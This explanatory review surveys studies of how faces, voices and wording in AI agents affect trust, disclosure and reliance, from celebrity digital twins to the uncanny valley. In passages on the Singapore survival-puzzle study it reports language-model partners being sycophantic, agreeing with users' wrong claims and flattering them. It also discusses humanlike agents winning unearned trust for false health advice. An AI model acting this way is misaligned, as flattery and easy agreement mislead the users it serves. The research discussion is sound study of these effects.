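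Jackman personally campaigns on skin cancer, so his face is more relevant to this message than to a shoe return. The extra trust looks benign because the advice was sound, but a persuasive likeness could just as well promote a useless cream. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, the team's own account of its work, lists user manipulation among its ethical concerns. The Warwick experiment measured intentions, and many people who intend to see a doctor never make the appointment.

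Fame and expertise may build trust in different ways. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase Decisions* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) found that celebrity twins influence buyers mainly through emotional trust, whereas expert twins also work through cognitive trust, the belief that an agent is competent and reliable. This is somewhat at odds with the simplest account of the halo effect, in which liking Jackman leads directly to confidence in his knowledge. It also suggests that copying a trusted doctor could be a more serious abuse than copying a film star, since patients have good reason to believe the doctor.

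### The same rejection from different faces

Lau and colleagues studied what happens when an avatar delivers bad news. Their analysis included 215 people from Britain, Germany and the United States who applied for an imaginary customer-support job. All identified as black or white and as men or women. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a black or white, male or female avatar. All four avatars had the same background and voice settings. The avatar asked four questions, such as how the applicant would handle a frustrated customer, and could add short follow-ups.

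The call lasted about three minutes. Applicants then rated how much they trusted the interviewer. Afterward, the same avatar rejected them in a recorded video, using the same script for everyone regardless of what they had said.

Average trust before the rejection was between 5.4 and 5.5 out of 7, and it did not depend on whether the avatar shared the applicant's race or gender. This was high for an interviewer whose decision had nothing to do with the interview. The applicants could not have known that, but in three minutes they had also learned very little about whether the avatar could judge them well. One had not realised that AI could "nod and respond to my pauses just like a real human would", but that ability is a weak reason to trust its hiring decisions.

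The avatar's appearance made some difference. Applicants rated black avatars higher than white avatars on cognitive trust, with averages of 5.64 and 5.28, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more willing to have another AI interview after meeting a black avatar (4.07 against 3.70 on a five-point scale). All four avatars ran on the same model with the same instructions, so nothing in their design made one a better interviewer than another. Lau and colleagues did not set out to explain the preference, and their data don't show its cause.

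Matching began to matter after the rejection, when applicants whose race differed from the avatar's agreed more strongly that their ethnicity had affected their treatment. Technical University of Munich's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, a news account of the study, describes them as more likely to attribute the rejection to bias. But both groups tended to disagree that their ethnicity had played a role, with averages of 2.19 for mismatched applicants and 1.82 for matched ones on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

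Applicants who shared both race and gender with the avatar and those who shared neither gave almost identical fairness ratings, 2.92 and 2.90 out of 5. Applicants who shared only gender (2.64) or only race (2.62) thought the outcome less fair. If people simply favoured their own group, those who shared neither should have given the lowest ratings. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed cues prompt closer scrutiny, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

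These effects are small, and each explains roughly 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Lau and colleagues also tested many outcomes, and the significant results have p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, so a few false positives would be unsurprising. *Hi. I’m Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024), a similar study with 218 participants, found no significant effect of the interviewer's gender or skin colour on the overall experience. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the interviewer in the 2024 study asked its questions in recorded video and the participants did not receive a rejection. The odd pattern in the fairness ratings needs replication before anyone designs a hiring system around it.

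If the results hold up, an avatar's appearance can also make users suspicious of a system without good reason. Even if an employer used one standard face to try to treat everyone alike, applicants would still differ in how fair they found the same decision.

### What voice and wording can do without a face

Every participant in Yuan's and Lau's experiments dealt with an agent that had a face. The experiments show that people respond differently to different faces, but they can't show how much trust comes from having a face at all. Two studies from 2026 suggest that an agent can win unearned trust without a face.

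Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which was a text chatbot that gave false health information (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

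Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a reply to the user's exact question seems tailored to that user. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style raises belief in true answers by the same amount. Still, the false answers became more believable for a reason unrelated to their content, even though there was no face on the screen.

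The researchers also tried to undo the effect. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could click if they wished, and the rest had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with a choice did so. People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, but that can't explain why trust fell among those who had to click.

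The evidence on voice is weaker. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports a survey by Andrew Chen and colleagues of 277 voice assistant users. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Enjoyment explained most of the link between a humanlike voice and lower perceived risk. But the survey did not assign voices at random, so the causation could run the other way. People who worry little about security may enjoy an assistant more and think of it more fondly.

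A celebrity twin usually copies a voice as well as a face, so some of the trust in a digital Jackman could come from his voice. *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR?* (2026) separates the two in an experiment with 30 people in virtual reality. The agent's visual style changed how much people trusted it, while the type of voice did not. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of voice. A visual effect also wouldn't prove that people need to see a moving face. A still photograph or the name "Hugh Jackman" above a text chat might bring much of the same goodwill, a possibility researchers could test cheaply.

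How much a face adds may depend on what the agent already has. If friendly wording has persuaded a user that somebody is there, a face may add little. Chen's survey hints at the opposite, because people's sense of risk declined more steeply the more comfortable they felt. If that were also true of faces, adding one to an agent with a pleasant voice would do more than adding one to an agent that sounds flat and mechanical. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* (2025), which reports four experiments by several of the researchers behind the digital Jackman, found that, with the technology of its time, people felt more affinity for virtual humans than for chatbots but otherwise responded to the two in much the same way.

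## The case that a face adds little or lowers trust

*Less Artificial, More Intelligent* found that people responded to virtual humans much as they did to chatbots. This would not surprise sceptics, who think users judge an agent mainly by the quality of its answers. They argue that a face can make an agent more pleasant, and that users will report this on a questionnaire, but that it changes little of what they do. A face also gives designers more to get wrong, such as lifeless eyes or a smile that arrives a second late.

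### Small effects, mostly on ratings

The sceptics argue against the "persona effect", which James Lester and colleagues named in 1997. Lester's team reported that a lifelike character in a learning program improved pupils' perceptions of the experience, even when the character did little. Many designers assumed that such characters would also help people learn and work.

Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) tested that assumption in a meta-analysis. They reviewed 46 studies informally and pooled 25 statistically, comparing interfaces with and without an embodied agent. Adding a face explained only about 2.5 percent of the variation in results. The effects were significantly larger on questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour such as task performance and memory.

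A percentage of variance can make an effect sound smaller than it is. Its square root is the correlation, here about 0.16, which for two equal groups means a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. That is close to the average advantage of 0.33 that Weisband and Kiesler found for computer forms. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the face would outscore a random person who didn't about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 for no effect, so the effect is small but not negligible. The split between ratings and behaviour is stronger support for the sceptics than the effect's size, because an average that mixes the two overstates how much a face changes what people do.

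Other researchers have also found that an agent's form affects attitudes more than behaviour. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) had an on-screen agent, a robot on a screen or a robot in the room conduct a health interview, and found large differences in attitudes but few in behaviour. In a 2019 experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp, people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but they decided whether to use its advice based on the quality of that advice. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) cites that experiment in a review of trust and humanlike appearance.

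An average can also hide the difference between good and bad agents. Mary Ellen Foster surveyed evaluations of embodied agents and found that agents with appropriate non-verbal behaviour improved the interaction in almost every study. Similarly, social cues in physical robots have small effects overall, but changes to a robot's face and movements can have medium to large effects on trust and social presence. A face on a phone may have smaller effects, because it isn't physically in the room with the user as a robot is.

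### Language-model agents with and without a body

The agents in the 2007 meta-analysis came long before language models. More recently, in *To Embody or Not*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025) gave 20 students at the Singapore University of Technology and Design two survival puzzles. In each, the students worked alone to rank 15 items by how much they would help survivors of a plane crash, then discussed the items with an AI partner for as long as they liked.

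Students did the desert puzzle with a virtual human, a realistic middle-aged man who spoke aloud, and the tundra puzzle with a text-only agent. Half did the desert puzzle first. Both partners ran on the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with nearly identical instructions to talk casually and be hard to persuade. The software delivered replies sentence by sentence to keep delays short.

After each discussion, the students answered open questions and rated their partner on 35 adjectives, which the researchers grouped into six scales from 1 to 7.

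| Students' assessment | Virtual human | Text-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Character | 4.51 | 4.88 |
| Sociability | 4.82 | 5.18 |
| Dynamism | 4.26 | 4.60 |
| Liked working with it | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Found it useful | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Would work with it again | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Complained that it gave in too easily | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Students rated both partners almost the same on the other two scales, dominance and submissiveness. Wang and colleagues compared the ratings with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences within each student and don't assume scores follow a bell curve. Only the difference in competence was significant (p = 0.01). A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, so even this result is borderline.

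The answers about usefulness are stronger evidence. Fewer students found the virtual human useful, and the difference is unlikely to be chance, whatever its cause. The published totals don't show how many students found both partners useful, but a paired test would give a p-value between 0.004 and 0.035 for any possible overlap.

The face may not explain this result. Students always did the desert puzzle with the virtual human, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who live in hot Singapore may be better at spotting bad advice about heat than about cold. The virtual human was also the only partner with a voice. Adding a voice-only agent and swapping the puzzles for half the students would have shown which of these differences mattered.

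*To Embody or Not* also reports that six participants, which it describes as "many", thought the embodied agent was more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with them and flatter them. Two said the same of the text-only agent, and a paired test on numbers this small could not reach significance. One of the six had wanted different opinions, but "he gave just my own ones back to me". Other students described the text-only agent's readiness to agree more kindly, calling it "agreeable" or open to suggestions.

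Wang and colleagues suggest that flattery seems less sincere from a humanlike agent. They cite an earlier finding that flattery reduced trust in a friendly chatbot and increased it in a less friendly one. But the students rated the two partners about equally friendly, so the explanation remains a guess.

Both partners did give in too easily. The model often agreed with students immediately, even when they were wrong, such as when one claimed that salt tablets were essential for survival. If the face made this easier to notice, it helped students judge their partner, even though it lowered the partner's ratings.

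*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) included the voice-only comparison that the Singapore study lacked. Ten people with training or experience in psychology or peer support played a distressed first-year student and talked to four versions of an agent for five to seven minutes each. The versions differed in whether they showed a virtual human and whether they followed a structure based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. Participants also thought the voice-only versions addressed their concerns better (8.15 against 7.2).

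Wen and colleagues reported averages and standard deviations (1.76 and 1.50 for trust) but no significance tests. If the difference between each participant's ratings of the voice and the virtual human varied by about as much, the margin of error with ten people would be roughly 1.1 points either way. The true difference in trust could then favour either version, and even the larger gap in how well the agent addressed concerns would fall within that margin. The versions may also have differed in voice and timing as well as the face, because the voice-only ones used ChatGPT's voice mode and the embodied ones used a virtual human from the company Soul Machines.

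The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant liked having "a friendly face that makes it easier to talk", while another found the virtual human's negative expressions distressing. A third preferred the voice alone because it left room to imagine someone trusted. Wen and colleagues report that younger participants tended to like the listening gestures and older ones felt pressure or stigma, but with ten people this is only a hypothesis. Role-players also have less at stake than students in real distress.

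*How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring* (2026) compares two language-model tutors, one text-based and one a talking video avatar, in introductory computer science and Python courses at two European universities. Both retrieved relevant material before answering. Students valued the avatar for much the same things as earlier text-only tutors, mainly explanations and help with practice. Active users rated it well as a communication partner but found its audio more helpful than its face.

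The researchers also classified 341 messages from the students. Most asked for information, and few involved setting goals or checking progress. The avatar prompted some messages about its character and others testing how human it was, which increased the share of conversation unrelated to learning. Talking about a tutor's face takes time away from the lesson, though a little small talk may do no harm and might keep some students coming back.

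Two other studies suggest that an agent's presentation matters less than how users perceive the agent. *Effects of Embodiment and Personality in LLM-Based Conversational Agents* (Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues, 2025) compared a dialogue-only agent with two animated humans that explained scientific topics. Users responded positively to all three, and found agents with strongly expressed personality traits more engaging than agents with weak ones. *Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) surveyed active users of AI assistants four times, starting with 618 people. Users' perception of AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to credibility through enjoyment and perceived intelligence, but whether they mainly typed or talked was not. Users had chosen for themselves whether to type or talk, and neither group's assistants had faces, so the survey is better evidence about voices than about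 avatars.

### The uncanny valley

A face could also lower trust. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but feel uneasy when a robot looks almost human. Liking recovers, he thought, only when the robot is practically indistinguishable from a person. This drop in liking is known as the uncanny valley. Mori's word for what drops, *shinwakan*, has no direct English equivalent, and researchers have measured it as familiarity, warmth or likability.

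Researchers have several theories about the unease. Nearly human figures might remind people of illness or death, or they might raise expectations that their behaviour doesn't meet. According to research that Alipour and colleagues review, the best-supported theory is perceptual mismatch, in which some features look more human than others, as when a realistic face has artificial eyes. A moving avatar can create a mismatch in more ways than a photograph can. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues found that people's sense of being with an embodied agent was weakest when its appearance and behaviour differed greatly in realism. A photorealistic face that freezes for two seconds before each reply might have this problem.

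Testing for an uncanny valley requires at least three levels of human likeness, preferably five or more, because comparing one cartoon with one realistic face can't reveal a dip between them. Participants also have to rate how human each figure looks and how eerie it feels.

Maya Mathur and David Reichling showed participants photographs of robots with a range of faces and had them decide how much of 100 virtual dollars to entrust to each one. Participants liked the nearly human robots less and entrusted less money to them. Alipour and colleagues consider this experiment perhaps the strongest evidence of an effect on trust. It measured trust through behaviour rather than a rating, but the robots appeared only in still photographs and never spoke.

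The wider evidence is mixed. Of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 41 tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust or something close to it, such as credibility or willingness to use the agent. Seventeen found a direct effect, 24 found an effect that depended on other factors or worked through them, and ten found none. Some studies fell into more than one group. Seven further studies did not produce an uncanny valley. The review's selection rules favoured studies in which a figure had made people uneasy, so its counts probably exaggerate how often realistic faces cause problems.

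Whether a nearly human robot lowers trust depends partly on the user's age. In a study of 255 people, younger and middle-aged adults trusted nearly human robots less, but older adults' trust kept rising with human likeness. In another study, of 505 people, trust dipped less when the robot was presented as a tutor than as a hotel clerk. The 119 participants in a third experiment found hyper-realistic avatars more uncanny than cartoonish ones but just as trustworthy.

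In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only saw images, videos or transcripts, and none of the 53 measured trust through people's behaviour in a live interaction. *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) covers 29 studies in which people did interact with an on-screen agent. The reviewers found significant evidence of the effect in eight and unclear results in the other 21. In one of the eight, people kept eye contact with an agent even when they found it uncanny. The reviewers rated 17 of the 29 studies as methodologically weak, 12 as moderate and none as strong. There is little evidence that a nearly human avatar usually loses a user's trust in conversation, although an unsettling face can clearly put some people off.

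### Whether better avatars change the results

Defenders of embodied agents reply that many of these experiments tested crude or slow avatars. The 2007 meta-analysis could only include the avatars of its time, and a stiff face that responds slowly might reduce trust even if a good one would raise it.

Some evidence supports them. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, combined 13 studies in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two kinds of avatar that no single study has tested together if other studies compared each with a third. People rated the most realistic avatars as the most trustworthy and those of medium realism as the eeriest. This fits Mori's graph if the most realistic avatars are past the uncanny valley. But the analysis compares avatars only with one another, so it can't show whether people trust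 the most realistic ones more than a voice alone.

The display may also matter. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which realistic virtual humans on a flat screen seemed eerier than abstract ones and earned no more trust. In virtual reality, the realistic ones seemed no eerier and people trusted them more. The virtual-reality group had only 26 people, so the experiment needs repeating, but it suggests that results from a laptop may not carry over to a headset.

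The recent language-model studies offer less support for the defenders' case. The Singapore team used a photorealistic figure and took care to keep delays short, and Wen's team used a commercial virtual human. Neither figure scored better than the version without a figure. But both were three-dimensional models, so the results may not apply to generated video like that of Vidu S1.

Better graphics may not be enough. Yee and colleagues found that adding an agent had a larger effect than animating it more realistically, although the most realistic animation available in 2007 was poor by current standards. Realism also raises expectations. In one study covered by *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents*, people expected a more humanlike agent to understand their emotions better. Improving the face without improving the software behind it may therefore disappoint users more,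 as happened when the virtual human tested by Mücksch and colleagues made errors.

Faster rendering would fix late smiles and frozen pauses, but it would not give an agreeable language model opinions of its own. Students might also ask a tutor even more often whether it is human if it were realistic enough to leave them unsure.

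## Whether the face or the absence of a human listener raises disclosure

Ellie might help people open up because her face and nods build rapport, or because people believe that nobody is judging their answers. Experimenters can find out which matters by comparing listeners that differ in as few ways as possible. The table lists five types of listener, from a person in the room to a text form.

| Listener | Person listening | Face | Voice | What a comparison with the next row isolates |
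|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the same room | Yes | Real | Yes | Physical presence and a real face |
| Avatar operated by a person | Yes | Animated | Yes | The human listener |
| Automated avatar | No | Animated | Yes | The face |
| Automated voice | No | None | Yes | The voice |
| Text form | No | None | No | |

Many experiments change more than one feature at once, for example by comparing a speaking avatar with a typed form, so the face may not be the cause of any difference. Comparing a human-operated avatar with an automated one also needs care, because operators tend to hold better conversations than software does.

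Changing the listener may also have different effects on how willing people say they are to talk, how long their answers are, and whether they admit stigmatised facts, such as heavy drinking.

### Taking away the human listener

In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance on socially desirable responding*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) asked 165 American students about their drinking. Some answered a human interviewer and some filled in an online survey. The other 114 exchanged typed messages with a chat program, which showed an animated face to some of them.

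Students reported an average of 3.7 alcoholic drinks in a typical week to the human interviewer, 5.2 to the chat program and 5.4 on the survey. They reported getting drunk 1.4 times in the past month to the interviewer, 3.4 times to the program and 2.5 times on the survey. When Schuetzler and colleagues combined the two questions and adjusted for age and sex, students reported significantly less drinking to the human than to the program, but their answers to the program and the survey did not differ significantly. Answers about exercise and vegetables did not differ significantly across the three, which fits impression management, since students have less reason to hide a missed workout.

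Nobody checked how much the students actually drank, but random assignment should have spread the heavy drinkers fairly evenly. The most likely explanation is therefore that students under-reported to the human interviewer. The interviewer, a 34-year-old man in professional clothes, sat opposite them and wrote down what they said. The other students typed their answers in a computer lab with privacy screens. The interviewer's presence, his face and having to answer aloud could each have made students less frank.

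Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022), in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, used human interviewers and varied whether people could see them. In 154 online interviews, they randomly assigned people to answer sensitive questions by video, audio, instant messages, email or a written survey. They found little evidence that the method changed what people disclosed. This suggests that seeing the listener's face matters less when the listener is human, but with about 22 people in each of seven groups, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

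Oates and colleagues also describe Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith's 1996 survey about sexual behaviour. People disclosed more when they entered their own answers into a computer than when an interviewer asked the questions and entered the replies. Tourangeau and Smith concluded that the interviewer's presence made the difference and that the computer itself had little effect.

Belief in a human listener has less consistent effects. Participants in the 2014 experiment were less afraid of being judged when they thought Ellie was automated. But in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as a human. The researchers said the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude" (PsyPost, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*),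 and participants did not rate that chatbot as significantly more trustworthy.

Garcia and Defendis (2019) reported in a conference poster, *Virtual Humans in Clinical Interviewing*, that people disclosed more to humans than to computers, but that those who thought nobody could see them disclosed more deeply. People may want to talk to a person without being seen by them. However, the second result depends on what participants perceived, and people who feel unseen may be more relaxed to begin with.

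### Adding a face to a voice

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 235 people that compared animated faces with a voice alone. One group met a human interviewer in person, and another heard only the interviewer's recorded voice. Two more groups heard the same voice from an animated face, which moved more in one version than in the other. The face's movements came from recordings of the interviewer.

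The survey asked about drinking, drug use and sex, as well as exercise and religious attendance. On ten questions, answers to the voice differed from answers to the human, usually because people disclosed more to the voice. On most of those ten, people also disclosed more to the voice than to either animated face. People answered the animated interviewers by clicking or typing, so embarrassment at speaking aloud doesn't explain why they disclosed less to them.

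Choosing those ten questions could have exaggerated the voice's advantage. If the voice-only group happened to include more drug users, for example, the drug questions were more likely to be among the ten, and the voice would then look better than any other format. But such chance differences would also have made the human interviewer look worse than usual and left the animated faces somewhere in between. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) instead reports few if any differences between answers to the animated faces and answers to the human, so the selection of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

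Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found much the same with open questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to an automated voice, a virtual human or a human interviewer, and measured disclosure using the students' own reports and trained judges' scores. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces, and disclosure to those two did not differ significantly. The main comparison pooled the virtual and human interviewers, so it doesn't show how much the virtual human contributed to the difference. But *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), which summarises the experiment, reports that people were more likely to disclose shame to the voice than to either the virtual human or the human interviewer.

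*Eliciting Information from Adults* (Hsu, 2020), a University of Otago study with 111 participants, compared a cartoon human face with a moving sound wave like the one Apple uses for Siri. A hidden person operated and voiced both, so the voice and the human listener stayed the same. The experimenters told some participants that a person was in control and others that a computer was. Participants gave more and better information about an embarrassing event in their lives to the sound wave than to the face, regardless of what they had been told. They also preferred the sound wave for embarrassing topics, particularly sex.

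A face on a screen may make it harder to concentrate, as well as causing embarrassment. People often look away from a listener while they think. In the same research, people interviewed about an event they had witnessed also remembered it better with the sound wave. Embarrassment probably doesn't explain that result, because a witness usually has nothing to be ashamed of.

These results are evidence against adding a face, but the faces tested were limited. Lind's animated interviewers used recorded movements, and Hsu's avatar could only blink, tilt its head and move its lips. Unlike Ellie, neither could nod in response to what someone said. Defenders of virtual interviewers can fairly reply that these faces had the disadvantages of a face that seems to watch the user, without the rapport that was supposed to outweigh them.

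Studies of people's stated willingness to disclose give different results from studies of their behaviour. Hsu's participants preferred the sound wave to the cartoon face for embarrassing topics, but overall they said they would rather talk to a human professional in person than to an avatar. Schuetzler's students apparently admitted less to a human than to a program. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* also cites a study in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an AI assistant. Perhaps people associate "professional" with help and "algorithm" with privacy. If so, the description of the listener may influence their answers as much as the listener does.

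### Adding a face to a typed chat

Schuetzler and colleagues found no significant effect of adding an animated face to their chat program. Among students who received generic replies, the face lowered reported drinking by 0.32 on a standardised scale, with a margin of error of about 0.67 either way, so the true effect could have been zero or about as large as the human interviewer's reduction of 0.92. The face was a looping animation that didn't react to what students typed.

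*Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, Stock and Groth, 2023) reports an Austrian experiment in which 178 people answered a text chatbot's questions. The chatbot appeared as a small stylised photograph of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle. People gave longer and more detailed answers when it had the woman's picture, especially about their greatest fear.

They were not clearly more willing to answer. The percentages work out to 6 of the 60 people who saw the woman, 6 of the 52 who saw the circle and 10 of the 66 who saw the robot skipping or evading at least one question. A person's greatest fear can also be private without being shameful, and many people will readily discuss a fear of spiders. And a still photograph can't look at the user, react or seem to disapprove, so the result is weak evidence about animated faces.

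### Longer answers without more admissions

Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026) tested a much more realistic face in *Talking Surveys*. They surveyed 80 British adults, using an interviewer that asked follow-up questions about either personality or everyday memory slips and distractions. Half spoke to a photorealistic video avatar, which they chose from six, and half typed to a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions for both groups.

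Answers to the avatar were about twice as long as answers to the chatbot, averaging 29.3 words against 14.3. But they contained only about 27 percent more personal details (an average of 1.68 against 1.32), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The study counted any personal detail, including a hobby, so this measure can't show whether people admitted to anything stigmatised.

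Speech probably accounts for much of the extra length of the answers given to the avatar. People took about 15 seconds to give a spoken answer and 22 to type a shorter one. Krajcovic and colleagues had no voice-only group, so they can't show that the face contributed anything. One participant found the conversation fairly natural "if I avoided looking at the screen", and 18 of the 40 people who spoke to the avatar said they would rather have typed.

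The increase in length was statistically significant for the personality questions (p = 0.003) but not for those about memory and attention (p = 0.07). Krajcovic and colleagues suggest that people were more cautious about memory and attention because the subject was more sensitive. With only 40 people in each survey, the two increases are too similar to support that explanation. People may also give shorter answers to a virtual interviewer than to a human one, as the title of *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* (2013) suggests.

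In a randomised trial published in 2025, Tingting Zhu and Elizabeth Broadbent at the University of Auckland measured both the length of people's answers and how much they admitted. Krajcovic and colleagues say the trial showed that humanlike agents encourage self-disclosure but discourage people from sharing sensitive health information. The trial's registration, *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* (2022), describes a plan to recruit at least 159 adults aged 18 to 35. Each would answer 24 questions from a speaking virtual human, a text chatbot with a still picture, or an online questionnaire. The table gives the completed trial's results for sensitive and positive subjects, taken from MedPath's summary.

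| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Admitting loneliness | Least to the virtual human, most on the questionnaire |
| Admitting sexual risk behaviour | No difference |
| Refusing at least one sensitive question | More often with the virtual human than with the chatbot; questionnaire in between |
| Words about a recent stressful event | More to the virtual human than to either alternative |
| Words about recent conflict or sadness | No difference |
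| Words about happy or grateful experiences | More to the virtual human than on the questionnaire; chatbot in between |

The results are more mixed than in the summary by Krajcovic and colleagues. People admitted less loneliness to the virtual human, but not less sexual risk, and they told it more about stress, which can also be a sensitive subject. Zhu and Broadbent had also planned to combine the answers to all the sensitive multiple-choice questions into one score. MedPath's summary gives separate results for loneliness and sexual risk but doesn't include that score, so the loneliness finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

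The groups differed in more than the face. People spoke to the virtual human and typed to the chatbot, which could explain both the longer answers and the refusals, since some things are easier to type than to say. The researchers also told the virtual human's users that it would continuously collect sound and video in order to hear them and make eye contact. Being on camera can make people feel watched even without a face on the screen. Some people in this group, but nobody in the other two, described feeling judged.

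Participants thought the chatbot was more humanlike than the virtual human, and their ratings of human likeness did not account for the differences in disclosure either.

The distinction between how much people say and what they admit explains only part of the conflict between these studies. It helps explain why Krajcovic and colleagues, who mainly counted words, found an advantage in using an avatar, while Lind and colleagues, who asked about drugs and sex, found a disadvantage. But in the studies by Pickard and Roster and by Hsu, participants answered open questions and still disclosed less to a face. If a face generally encouraged people to talk, they should have disclosed more.

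The results depend more on what researchers compared the avatar with. People say more to an avatar than they type, at least partly because they are speaking. All three experiments that compared a face with a voice alone found that people disclosed less to the face. No study here shows that adding an animated face to a voice lengthens answers. A face seems to reduce admissions of stigmatised facts or leave them unchanged. Hsu's study, the only one to compare willingness directly, also found that people were more willing to discuss embarrassing subjects with the faceless listener. These findings make it less likely that the virtual interviewer's face explains the extra symptoms that service members reported to it.

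### Nods, murmurs and relevant replies

On some questions in Lind's experiment, people disclosed less to the face that moved more, and on the rest they disclosed about as much to either face. This gives little reason to expect that movement alone makes people more open, though a better-animated face still might if its movements showed that it was listening.

Conrad and colleagues compared facial movement with the ability to hold a conversation. A virtual interviewer asked 73 people about housing, jobs and purchases. They answered on behalf of fictional characters, so the researchers could check whether the answers were correct, but nobody revealed anything personal. The interviewer's face moved either a lot or a little. Using the Wizard of Oz method, the researchers also made some versions better at explaining what their questions meant, such as what counts as a bedroom.

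People gave more accurate answers when the virtual interviewer could clarify its questions. They also looked at it more and found it less distant. Extra facial movement made people smile and nod more but did not improve their accuracy. They also rated the livelier face as less natural. Smiling at a virtual interviewer is a social response and isn't evidence of openness.

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, studied backchannels. Each of 36 young adults talked with a female avatar three times, about a stressful event in the past, one in the last week and one they expected soon. In one version the avatar spoke and looked at the participant but otherwise stood still. In another it nodded and gestured, and in the third it also said "mhm". The same language model wrote the avatar's replies in all three versions.

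The three versions did not differ significantly in rapport (p = 0.56), perceived empathy (p = 0.49) or engagement (p = 0.26). Fourteen people preferred the nodding version, 12 the still one and 8 the one that also said "mhm", while 2 noticed no difference. Gedeus and colleagues had calculated from a 10-person pilot that 22 participants would be enough to detect the effect they expected, so the sample was not obviously too small. Women reported more rapport and empathy than men did across all three versions.

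The backchannels were crude, however, because the software produced one about every seven seconds while the person was speaking, regardless of what they were saying. Twenty-five participants spoke well of the nods, but 15 had mixed or negative views of the "mhm", partly because it interrupted them. One found it artificial, saying "I knew this wasn't honest feedback". No version used "mhm" without nods, so the experiment tested the sound only as an addition to nodding. The researchers did not record the conversations, for privacy reasons, so they could not measure whether nodding changed how much people said or what they admitted.

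An agent's replies may affect disclosure more than its facial movements do. Schuetzler and colleagues gave some students a chat program that tailored its replies to their answers. A student who mentioned swimming might read "Water sports are fun. How often do you go?", while others received "What else do you enjoy doing?" whatever they typed. The replies differed only during the opening small talk, yet students who received relevant replies later reported getting drunk 2.6 times in the past month, compared with 4.2 times for the others (p = 0.04, two-sided).

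Schuetzler and colleagues think the relevant replies made the program seem able to understand the students, and therefore to judge them. The effect was clear only in the version without a face. It was about a third as large in the version with one, but the experiment was too small to establish that the effects differed.

An interviewer that understands what people say can better explain what counts as a bedroom, but it may also make the same people less honest about how often they get drunk. Ellie's vague replies may therefore have been an advantage. The tradeoff is awkward for interviewers built on language models, because these models are best at giving relevant replies.

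## Whether people follow bad advice more often when it comes from a face

A face might make people more likely to follow both good and bad advice from an agent, or it might make bad advice harder to recognise. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if the agent is sometimes wrong and they count separately how often people follow its right and wrong advice.

### How to measure over-reliance

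As probabilities, over-reliance is P(follow | advice wrong) and under-reliance is P(ignore | advice right), where the bar means "given that". Someone who follows everything scores 100 percent on over-reliance and 0 on under-reliance, so neither number alone shows how well people tell good advice from bad. For that, researchers can use d′ ("d prime"), a measure of discrimination from the psychology of perception:

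d′ = z(follow | right) − z(follow | wrong)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The measure d′ assumes that people form an impression of how sound each piece of advice is, and follow it if the impression is good enough. It is the gap between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make. If a face only lowers the standard for "good enough", people follow more of both right and wrong advice, and d′ stays the same. If a face makes right and wrong advice seem more alike, d′ falls.

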